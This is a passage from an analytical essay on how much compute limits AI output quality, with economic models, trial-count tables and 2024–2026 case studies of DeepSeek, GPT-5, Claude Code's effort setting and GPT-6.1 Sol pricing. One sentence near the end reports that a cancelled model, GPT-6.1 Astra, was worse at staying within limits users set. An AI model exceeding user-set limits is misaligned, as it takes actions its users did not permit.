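The slope has to come from the model under test, at a budget close to the one it actually has. The figure of 11.7 is an average over six models, and the two oldest, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than the rest. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the slope at the end of each curve from its last doubling:

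local slope = (score at full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀(2).

They call the remaining growth weak if this slope is below 1 point per tenfold increase. When efficiency doubles, the next doubling is predicted to add as much as the last.

The factor m must also reflect the whole cost of a task. Experiments accounted for most of the spending in METR's NanoGPT contest. If they make up 80% of the cost, doubling the agent's token efficiency frees only 10% of the budget, so m is about 1.1, not 2.

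### Compute as a resource with a shadow price

In economics, the shadow price of a limited resource is the improvement in the best achievable result from one more unit of it. Let Q*(C) be the highest quality a system can reach with compute C when everything else stays fixed. The shadow price of compute is then

λ = dQ*/dC,

and quality is compute-bound when λ is positive.

The size of λ matters as well as its sign. On a logarithmic curve, λ is about 0.43 × s / C. With a slope of 11.7, adding 100,000 tokens gains about 0.48 points at a budget of 1 million tokens but only 0.05 points at a budget of 10 million. Doubling either budget gains 3.5 points. A practical test therefore needs a threshold for a noticeable gain, such as 1 point per tenfold increase.

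Compute can have a positive shadow price even when a company has bought the right amount of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard rule that a cost-minimising company buys each input until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of output. Extra compute would still help such a company, but no more than the same money spent on staff. Compute is the tighter limit only if another dollar of it would add more output than another dollar of anything else, which can happen when a company can't get more chips at the going price.

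### How to read the result

If output quality rises as much as predicted, that is evidence that compute was limiting quality at that point on the curve. It doesn't show that the next tenfold increase will help as much, or that compute is the only limit, since better data might also raise quality.

A shortfall has several possible causes, and each calls for a different check:

| Possible cause | What would point to it |
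|---|---|
| The saving went elsewhere | Compute per task did not rise |
| The agent stops early | Runs end with much of the budget unused |
| Nobody can pick out the right answer | More runs contain a correct attempt, but the final answers are no better |
| The task has a ceiling | Harder tasks of the same kind still improve |
| The model lacks knowledge | Scores rise when it gets the missing information |

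Early stopping is a real danger, since most of the runs without feedback in McFadyen's study ended before the tokens ran out.

If quality rises more than predicted, the innovation probably did more than save compute. It may also have improved the model's reasoning. Another possibility is that the slope used for the prediction was too low, for example because the increase in effective compute reached a steeper part of an S-shaped curve.

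Two controls help to separate these explanations. The first gives the old software m times as many chip-hours. If it then scores the same as the new software on the original budget, the innovation had the same effect as extra chips. The second runs the new software with the original number of tokens. Its score should equal the old software's original score, and any difference means that the innovation changed the outputs.

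### Why the outputs have to stay the same

The cleanest test uses an innovation that makes the same calculation run faster, such as FlashAttention or exact speculative decoding. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a recent example from OpenAI, which used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to find work in OpenAI's inference code that the chips could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. The tester can measure m for such changes by timing the calculation, without using test scores.

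Many innovations change what the model writes, and researchers usually calculate their compute multipliers from gains in quality. Using such a multiplier to predict the quality gain would be circular. Suppose a new training method adds 3.5 points at the same budget. On a slope of 11.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, that equals the gain from doubling compute, so the method gets a multiplier of 2. Putting 2 back into the formula returns the same 3.5 points. The prediction would match whatever the method did, even if compute had never been the limit. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a 3-point gain would imply a multiplier of 10³⁰.

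A multiplier measured in one setting can still give a real prediction in another. For example, a developer could measure it on small models and use it to predict the quality of a large one. This mainly tests whether the multiplier stays constant with scale. Cunningham and colleagues treat better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable in their calculations, but warn that this is valid only if the multiplier stays constant. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some multipliers grow with scale.

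When the outputs stay the same and the whole saving goes back into the same tasks, an efficiency gain is equivalent to more chips, so it reveals only what a larger compute budget with the old software would have revealed. Studying such a gain is mainly useful to people who can't vary the budget themselves but can observe its effects.

### How many trials it takes

Whether a single run succeeds is partly luck, so it takes many runs to detect a small difference. Suppose the old and new software each work on their own random sample of tasks, with a success rate p near 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the comparison needs about

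16 × p × (1 − p) / Δ² ≈ 4 / Δ²

independent trials, with Δ written as a fraction. The table applies this to FrontierMath's slope and to a slope of 1.0, the value for SWE-Bench Pro.

| Efficiency gain | Predicted gain, slope 11.7 | Trials per arm | Predicted gain, slope 1.0 | Trials per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | 1.1 points | 31,000 | 0.1 points | 4.3 million |
| 2× | 3.5 points | 3,300 | 0.3 points | 440,000 |
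| 10× | 11.7 points | 290 | 1.0 point | 40,000 |

A 20% cut in the cost of each token corresponds to the 1.25× row. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI claims that its new inference code saves about this much. The resulting gain of 1.1 points would be too small to notice in an ordinary benchmark run. McFadyen's team ran each model 60 times on FrontierMath in each feedback condition. Comparing two separate groups of 60 independent runs could reliably detect only a difference of about 26 points or more.

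Confirming the size of a gain is harder than showing that it isn't zero. With 3,300 trials per arm, the 95% margin of error is about ±2.4 points, so a measured gain of 3.5 points would be consistent with any slope from about 4 to 20 points per tenfold increase.

The curve predicts no gain on the flatter benchmark, so finding none isn't evidence that the efficiency gain failed. That benchmark is more useful as a control. If scores rise on FrontierMath but not on SWE-Bench Pro, extra compute is a plausible explanation. If they rise by several points on both, the new software probably changed the outputs.

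Running both arms on the same tasks reduces the number of trials needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. On a hypothetical benchmark, a model might always solve 30% of the tasks, never solve another 30%, and solve the remaining 40% half the time. Only results in the last group vary between runs, so the average variance falls from 0.25 to 0.10, and the trials needed to detect a difference of 3.5 points fall from 3,300 to 1,300 per arm.

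A tester could narrow the test further to the uncertain 40% of tasks, where the same overall gain amounts to 8.75 points. This version takes about 520 trials per arm, but it would miss any gain from tasks that the larger budget makes solvable for the first time. To avoid bias, the tester has to choose the tasks using results from earlier runs.

Letting each run continue past its original budget is even more efficient. The gain is the share of runs that first succeed between the old budget and the new one. About 220 continued runs measure a 3.5-point gain as precisely as two separate arms of 3,300 runs each. But a score measured this way can't fall as the budget grows. Greenblatt's objection to METR's curves, that an agent might have worked differently if it had known its budget from the start, also applies here.

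None of these methods makes up for a shortage of tasks. Running 3,300 trials on FrontierMath's 12 problems would mean attempting each one 275 times. That would measure the gain on those problems precisely but provide little evidence about other mathematics.

### The same test for training

In pretraining, an m-fold efficiency gain should reduce the reducible loss to m^(−γ) times its old value. With γ between 0.154 and 0.178, doubling efficiency should remove 10% to 12% of that loss. On Besiroglu's refit, this would lower the total loss of a model like Chinchilla from 1.974 to about 1.956. To get this reduction, the developer would have to use the freed compute to train a model with about 1.4 times the parameters on about 1.4 times the text.

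The test would almost certainly miss a shortage of text that had just begun. At Chinchilla's size, doubling the parameters alone removes 11.1% of the reducible loss, compared with 11.6% for the balanced increase. The shortfall becomes clear only after a developer has used much more compute on the same text. Another doubling would remove about 7% after ten times the compute, and about 4% after a hundred times.

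For reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems, the benefit of an efficiency gain depends heavily on the starting point. On Khatri's curve with B = 2, doubling effective compute takes a model from 50% of its eventual gain to 80%. If the model starts with ten times as much compute, the same doubling takes it only from 99% to 99.75%.

The factor m must come from training speed, not inference speed. Training is also harder to repeat. A developer can run thousands of short tasks but may train only one large model, and part of any difference between two models comes from their random starting parameters and the order of the training text. Training small models repeatedly takes little compute, but the developer then has to extrapolate to the large one.

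### Where the savings go

In practice, a developer doesn't have to put savings back into the same tasks. It can cut prices, serve more users, answer faster or run more experiments, none of which necessarily improves a given answer. After its efficiency gains in July 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models and offered a faster mode for the third. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models, so the size of a price cut is a poor measure of the efficiency gain behind it.

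When efficiency lowers the cost of a resource, people tend to use more of it, which offsets some of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If total use ends up higher than before, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: efficiency has to improve, and demand has to respond to price.

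The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures that response. If prices fall by the full efficiency gain m, customers buy m^ε times as many tokens, and the compute needed to serve them changes by a factor of m^(ε − 1). For a doubling of efficiency:

| Elasticity | Tokens sold | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 0.7× |
| 1 | 2× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 2.8× | 1.4× |

At an elasticity of 1, the extra demand uses exactly as many chips as the efficiency gain freed, leaving none for better answers to existing requests.

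The best available estimates are close to that value. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models. They compared day-to-day price differences between companies offering the same model, and their preferred estimates are just above 1. They conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. Some of the measured response must come from customers switching between sellers, so demand in the whole market probably responds less. But comparing daily prices can't capture demand from new products that take months to build.

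Over longer periods, buyers seem to have spent much of the saving on better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of models that led the field in 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, while the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant. Customers can therefore get better answers by switching models, even when each model's own answers stay the same.

The test depends on whether people bring more tasks or use more compute on each. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) similarly distinguishes market growth from a shift towards agents that need more compute. Only the shift increases compute per task. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found signs of both. It describes demand as inelastic overall, but people used some very cheap models for far more tasks, with longer inputs and more iterations. This evidence is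 weak, since those models may have become popular for reasons other than price.

Compute saved by an efficiency gain can also go into new products. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, Meta found that its electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains, because those gains encouraged new uses. If output quality stays flat after an efficiency gain, that is therefore only weak evidence that compute doesn't limit quality, unless compute per task has also risen.

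### One task, one model or a whole company

The logarithmic formula describes the average over a benchmark and can be far off for a single task, so predicting the result for one task requires that task's own curve of success against compute. For example, with independent attempts and a perfect checker, doubling the number of attempts raises a 50% chance of success to 75%, but a 1% chance only to about 2%.

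For a whole model, the result depends on what people use it for. Suppose that 20% of tasks have a slope of 11.7, the rest have a slope of 0.1, and all use the same amount of compute. Doubling the compute for every task raises average quality by 0.7 points. If all the saved compute goes to the tasks with the steeper slope instead, they get six times their old budget and average quality rises by 1.8 points. The same efficiency gain can therefore improve quality a little or a lot, depending on how well the developer allocates the saved compute.

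An AI company produces new research as well as answers, and compute is only one of its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. An efficiency gain could therefore let the company run many more experiments without visibly changing its current models.

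Historical data can't easily show how much this would speed up research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that software progress and compute grew together, so gains that seem to come from better software may have depended on the growing supply of chips. A period with fixed hardware would help separate their effects.

More efficient inference also gives a company more AI labour of the same quality. Tadepalli distinguishes this from making AI more capable, which reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. In Tadepalli's model, research tasks complement each other, so extra AI labour helps less and less as long as some tasks still need people.

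### Can research labour replace compute?

Whether compute limits a whole company depends on how easily researchers can substitute for it. With more researchers, a company might choose its experiments more carefully and so need fewer experiments, or the researchers might wait longer for chips.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result. Suppose labour and research compute have equal weight, and a company gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute. Its effective research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2, only about 2-fold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is 0.

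Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by increasing compute per employee by a larger factor than its relative price fell, σ is above 1.

Their baseline version counts raw research compute. The alternative counts how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, because bigger models may need bigger experiments.

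| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute price calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

In the main estimates, labour substitutes easily for raw compute but not at all for frontier-scale experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) for frontier-scale experiments is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but one check gives a σ of 0.89 for raw compute, which is below 1, while the main estimate is above 1.

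Neither version is convincing. If the baseline were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, but it changes it completely. The alternative has a serious data problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of possible frontier experiments constant, so all the variation in experiments per employee comes from headcount.

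The assumed ratio is also far from the OpenAI estimate that Cunningham cites, in which research used nine times as much compute as final training. The two sources may define research differently. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect σ unless the actual ratio changed over the decade.

The two versions have different implications for an efficiency gain. If raw compute is what matters, doubling its efficiency gives researchers twice as much effective compute. If frontier-scale experiments are what matter, a company can run twice as many only if it keeps its largest model at the same effective size. If it instead uses the gain to double that model's effective size, each frontier experiment also needs twice the effective compute, so the company can run no more of them than before.

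Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and experimental compute to research teams. As a cheaper alternative, companies could ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

It would be hard to tell the possibilities apart from the survey answers. With equal weights, doubling compute alone multiplies research effort by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2, and few managers could guess precisely enough to distinguish the two. A tenfold increase would multiply it by 1.8 or 4.3, respectively, so asking about that would be more informative, though it would be further from anything the managers had experienced.

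## What have real changes in efficiency and compute budgets shown?

In four well-documented cases between December 2024 and September 2026, a company changed how much compute its models used or how much work it got from that compute. None isolates the effect of compute on quality, because something else always changed too. The closest to a clean test came in March and April 2026, when Anthropic's coding tool did less reasoning by default for five weeks with the same models, and users complained that it had become worse.

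### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that reportedly cost $5.6 million to train. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia's share price then fell by about 17%, apparently because investors thought cheaper training would reduce demand for chips.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits several changes for the low cost. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less time and memory, and scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while they calculated.

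DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a twelfth of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek reports that V3 outperformed other open models.

The table adds up the chip-hours that DeepSeek has published for both models. The R1 rows come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reports runs of about 198 and 80 hours on 512 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

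| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $203,000 |
| R1, further training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1, preparing example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,871,000 |

The three R1 rows total about $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports this as R1's cost, in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model.

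The $5.6 million covers only V3's official training, not earlier research or the experiments that compared designs and data. The R1 figure leaves out pilot work on a smaller model. DeepSeek also distilled reasoning ability from an R1-series model into V3. The 5,000 hours of post-training probably don't include training that R1-series model, since R1-Zero alone took 20 times as many hours. Outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

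Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites unconfirmed reports in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. That many chips could have done V3's official training in about two and a half days. The cost of the run is therefore a poor guide to the company's spending on AI.

Amodei argued that even the official figure was ordinary progress. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and he expected the cost of training an equally good model to have fallen three- to fourfold since then. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind on the scaling curve, so a cost up to eight times lower would be on trend. Eight times V3's cost is about $45 million, which is consistent with what he said Sonnet cost.

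This argument depends on two guesses, the yearly rate of progress and the factor of two, and it comes from the head of a competing company. If V3 were as good as Sonnet, the trend would account for only a three- to fourfold saving. If Sonnet also cost $30 million, DeepSeek's saving would be more than fivefold, which is ahead of the trend.

DeepSeek reached a given level of quality with less compute, but this doesn't show what happens to quality when efficiency improves and the budget stays the same. The comparison is with other companies' models, which differ in data and purpose as well as efficiency.

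### Do companies put the savings into smarter models?

Amodei's essay also claims that companies respond to efficiency gains by spending more, so that the gains end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models". In his example, a $1 million model solves 20% of the tasks on a coding test, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. If a new method doubles efficiency, a company can get 40% for $5 million. On the same curve, it can instead keep spending $10 million and get 46%.

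OpenAI's later spending fits this claim. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the company's research and development compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Both figures are uncertain and come from press reports of OpenAI's projections, and the 2024 figure assumes that OpenAI writes off some of its compute over two years.

But a budget that rises by 80% while efficiency improves is weak evidence that companies reinvest the whole saving. OpenAI might still have spent $9 billion if efficiency had not improved, because its competitors were spending more and investors were willing to pay. It might also have spent more if better methods had not reduced the compute it needed. The larger budget could also have contributed to the efficiency gains, since more compute for experiments helps researchers find better methods.

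The claim is also hard to refute with budget figures. Constant and rising budgets both fit it, because even a company that keeps its budget constant uses the entire saving for more effective compute. Only a falling budget would clearly count against it. Budgets set just before DeepSeek's release and revised just after it would be better evidence, if nothing else had changed the companies' plans.

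Total spending doesn't measure what the compute produced, either. Much of it goes to experiments, and customers receive part of the efficiency gains as lower prices. Amodei notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. Lower prices for running a model don't contradict the literal claim, which is about training budgets, but they do mean that some of the benefit of efficiency doesn't appear as higher quality.

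### GPT-5 and its smaller training run

GPT-5 is harder to reconcile with the claim. OpenAI had a more efficient way to train models and used it on a smaller scale than before. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

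The main change was in post-training, which here mostly means reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, most language models had until then received about 100 times as much pretraining compute as post-training compute. With the techniques behind reasoning models, developers could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, a developer who used to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI estimated the factor of 10 from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

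OpenAI did not use the new techniques with GPT-4.5's full training budget, which might have produced a still better model. Epoch AI suggests that the company lacked the time, the training tasks and the compute for experiments. Reinforcement learning on a larger model takes longer to test, and Anthropic's models were already ahead in coding. On this account, compute for the final run wasn't the tightest constraint, but compute may still have limited the company as a whole, because it needed chips to find out how to scale the new method.

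Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, so the saving doesn't seem to have reduced total compute use. Amodei's claim therefore fits this case if "training smarter models" includes research for later models, but not if it means putting every saving into the next model's final training run.

### What the longer answers do to the comparison

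Unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 could reason at length before answering, so the two models differ in inference compute as well as training compute. Most of the exchange rates discussed earlier imply that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes 5 to 100 times as much inference compute. Ord's comparison of two Claude models found that one gave answers up to 30 times as long as the other's on hard mathematics, which is within that range. Longer reasoning could therefore account for much of GPT-5's advantage on such tasks.

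Longer answers can also use up the saving. Suppose a developer takes the cheaper option in Epoch AI's illustration and saves $180 million on training. Under Chinchilla's rule, the new model has about 3.2 times fewer parameters. If its answers are ten times as long, each one takes about 3.2 times as much compute as an answer from the larger model. The smaller model then costs more for training and serving together if serving the larger one would have cost more than about $83 million over its lifetime.

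A fair comparison would give both models the same inference budget per task, but even that wouldn't isolate the effect of the new training. GPT-4.5 had not learned to use long reasoning, so extra tokens would have helped it less. Epoch AI also notes that a larger model may have written some of the smaller one's training text, which creates the same compute-accounting problem as distillation.

GPT-4.5 is also weaker evidence against pretraining than its reputation suggests. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them all within eight months in 2024, which left little time for its methods to improve. Assuming GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, its gains over GPT-4 matched or exceeded the trend.

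That result depends on an estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, and it applies one company's trend to another company's models. It is compatible with OpenAI's apparent disappointment, because a model can improve as much as expected from its extra compute and still be worse than a competitor's model made with better methods. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

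Over a longer period, progress looks more like an efficiency gain on a nearly fixed training budget. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, and those runs did not always produce the best models. Models can therefore improve a lot without much more compute in the final training run, though the newer models also benefited from better data, more experiments and more inference compute.

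### A cut in Claude Code's reasoning

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programming with its Claude models. Its effort setting controls how much a model reasons while it works. When Claude Opus 4.6 became available in the tool in February 2026, the default effort was high. Anthropic lowered it to medium on 4 March and restored it to high on 7 April.

This was a change in inference compute with the same weights, meaning the same trained parameters. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem from 23 April, also describes two other changes that made the tool worse:

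| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less reasoning per task |
| Faulty update to the handling of idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | The model lost its earlier reasoning |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter messages and worse code |

The faulty update was meant to save compute by giving the model less text to process. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the tool was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model then no longer had its reasons for earlier changes, and it repeated itself. The deletions also prevented it from reusing stored calculations, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster. In these sessions, quality fell even though requests probably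 used more compute.

The instruction to write less set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless a task needed more. A later test, which removed individual lines from the prompt, revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The drop was due to the prompt change, not the lower effort setting.

The lower effort setting was the only one of the three changes in effect from 4 to 25 March, so this period gives the best evidence about the effects of less reasoning. Anthropic says its tests had found "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort, with much less delay on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic decided it had made the wrong tradeoff. Most users had kept the medium default, even after the company made the setting easier to see.

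Slightly lower test scores and strong complaints can both be accurate. If less reasoning reduced success on each step from 99% to 98.5%, success on a task of 100 independent steps would fall from 37% to 22%. Scores on a benchmark of short tasks would hardly change, but a programmer who gives an agent long tasks would notice more failures. Anthropic did not publish the scores or token counts behind its description, so outsiders cannot calculate how much quality was lost per token saved.

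User reports alone can't provide one either. People who notice a problem are more likely to post than people who don't, and once complaints spread, others start looking for mistakes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first reports from normal variation in feedback, and its tests did not initially reproduce the problems.

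The change in default effort doesn't explain some of the complaints. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD. It found that Claude had begun to read fewer files before editing code and to need more correction. This shift ran from late February into early March, so it began before the default changed.

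In early February, Opus 4.6 had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason, and this may have contributed. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis was probably based partly on misread data, because Anthropic had hidden part of the reasoning from view without reducing it. A Microsoft researcher complained of sloppy work even at the maximum effort setting, which a lower default can't explain.

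### Was Anthropic short of compute?

Many users suspected that Anthropic had reduced effort because it didn't have enough chips. Nolan gives several reasons for the suspicion. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by April, it had suffered outages, and it had tightened usage limits at peak hours. It had also announced fewer large data centre deals than some competitors. OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough compute, though OpenAI, as a competitor, has an interest in saying so.

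An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to serve demand, and Anthropic repeated in the postmortem that it never does so intentionally. Cherny said users had complained that Claude used too many tokens. The main reason Anthropic gives is long delays, which had made the program appear frozen to some users while the model was thinking.

The delay is a plausible reason for the change even at a company with plenty of chips. A model generates its reasoning one token after another, so adding chips can shorten the wait only so much. But according to the postmortem, medium effort also helped users get more out of their usage limits, and those limits ration compute. The public evidence therefore doesn't rule out a compute shortage as one of several motives.

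Whatever the motive for the change, reducing reasoning with fixed weights made the tool worse for at least some demanding work, so more inference compute would have improved that work at the medium setting. This doesn't mean the improvement was worth its cost. Subscribers paid a fixed fee, so the only downsides of higher effort for them were longer waits and reaching their limits sooner. Their preference for it would be better evidence of its value if they had paid for each extra token.

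### Savings taken as lower prices

Some releases in 2026 offered similar quality at a lower price, so customers got at least part of the saving. In late September, for example, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that the model nearly matches GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, on coding, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of Astra's standard token prices.

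Independent tests broadly support the claim. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) compares the models on an index that combines several benchmarks:

| Model | Score relative to GPT-5.6 Sol | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | about +1 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +5 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about +6 | $3.26 |

The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol nearly halved the cost and hardly changed the score. The next step raised the score by 4 points and cut the cost by another 31%. OpenAI could therefore make answers both better and cheaper, but the figures don't show how much better the answers would have been if it had spent the whole saving on quality.

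They also don't show how much compute OpenAI saved. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol writes about 10% to 30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol, at the same price per output token. The lower cost per task must therefore come from fewer input tokens or a larger discount on input text the system has already processed. OpenAI halved the price of such text. The cut may reflect a technical improvement or a commercial decision, and customers can't tell which from their bills.

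OpenAI's own figures vary more between tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, the company reports that GPT-6.1 Sol equals Astra on a coding benchmark at a fifth of the cost and comes within 2.1 points of it on a computer-use test at a seventh of the cost. On Terminal-Bench Science, GPT-6.1 Sol more than doubles GPT-6 Sol's score, but Astra leads with 68.1%.

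Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* gives OpenAI's figures for the average cost of a Terminal-Bench Science task: $5.47 for GPT-6.1 Sol, $23.21 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and $23.80 for Astra. These are OpenAI's claims about its own product and a competitor's, on one benchmark. They compare GPT-6.1 Sol's cost with that of other models, but don't show whether Anthropic had made Opus 5.5 more efficient than its predecessor.

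Claude Sonnet 5.5, another new Anthropic model, also came close to the top of the index, scoring 2 points below Opus 5.5, but it used more output tokens per task than any other model Artificial Analysis had measured. A company's cheaper model can therefore come close to its best one in quality by using more inference compute, not only by being more efficient.

Public releases may also understate what a company can do with its compute. OpenAI had just cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Digital Trends describes as more capable on complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. The quality of the best model on sale therefore depended partly on safety decisions.

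One result suggests that spending the saving on more reasoning would not always have made GPT-6.1 Sol better. On a separate index of coding agents, Artificial Analysis found that the model scored 3 points higher at its second-highest effort setting than at its highest. At the lower setting, it scored a point higher than Astra for less than 15% of the cost per task. The 3-point difference may be partly chance, but it gives no sign that the amount of reasoning was still limiting coding quality.

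Customers can also spend the saving on repeated attempts at the same task. A programmer can run GPT-6.1 Sol about four and a half times for the price of one task with Astra. If software tests can identify a working solution, the extra attempts could raise the success rate well above that of a single run.
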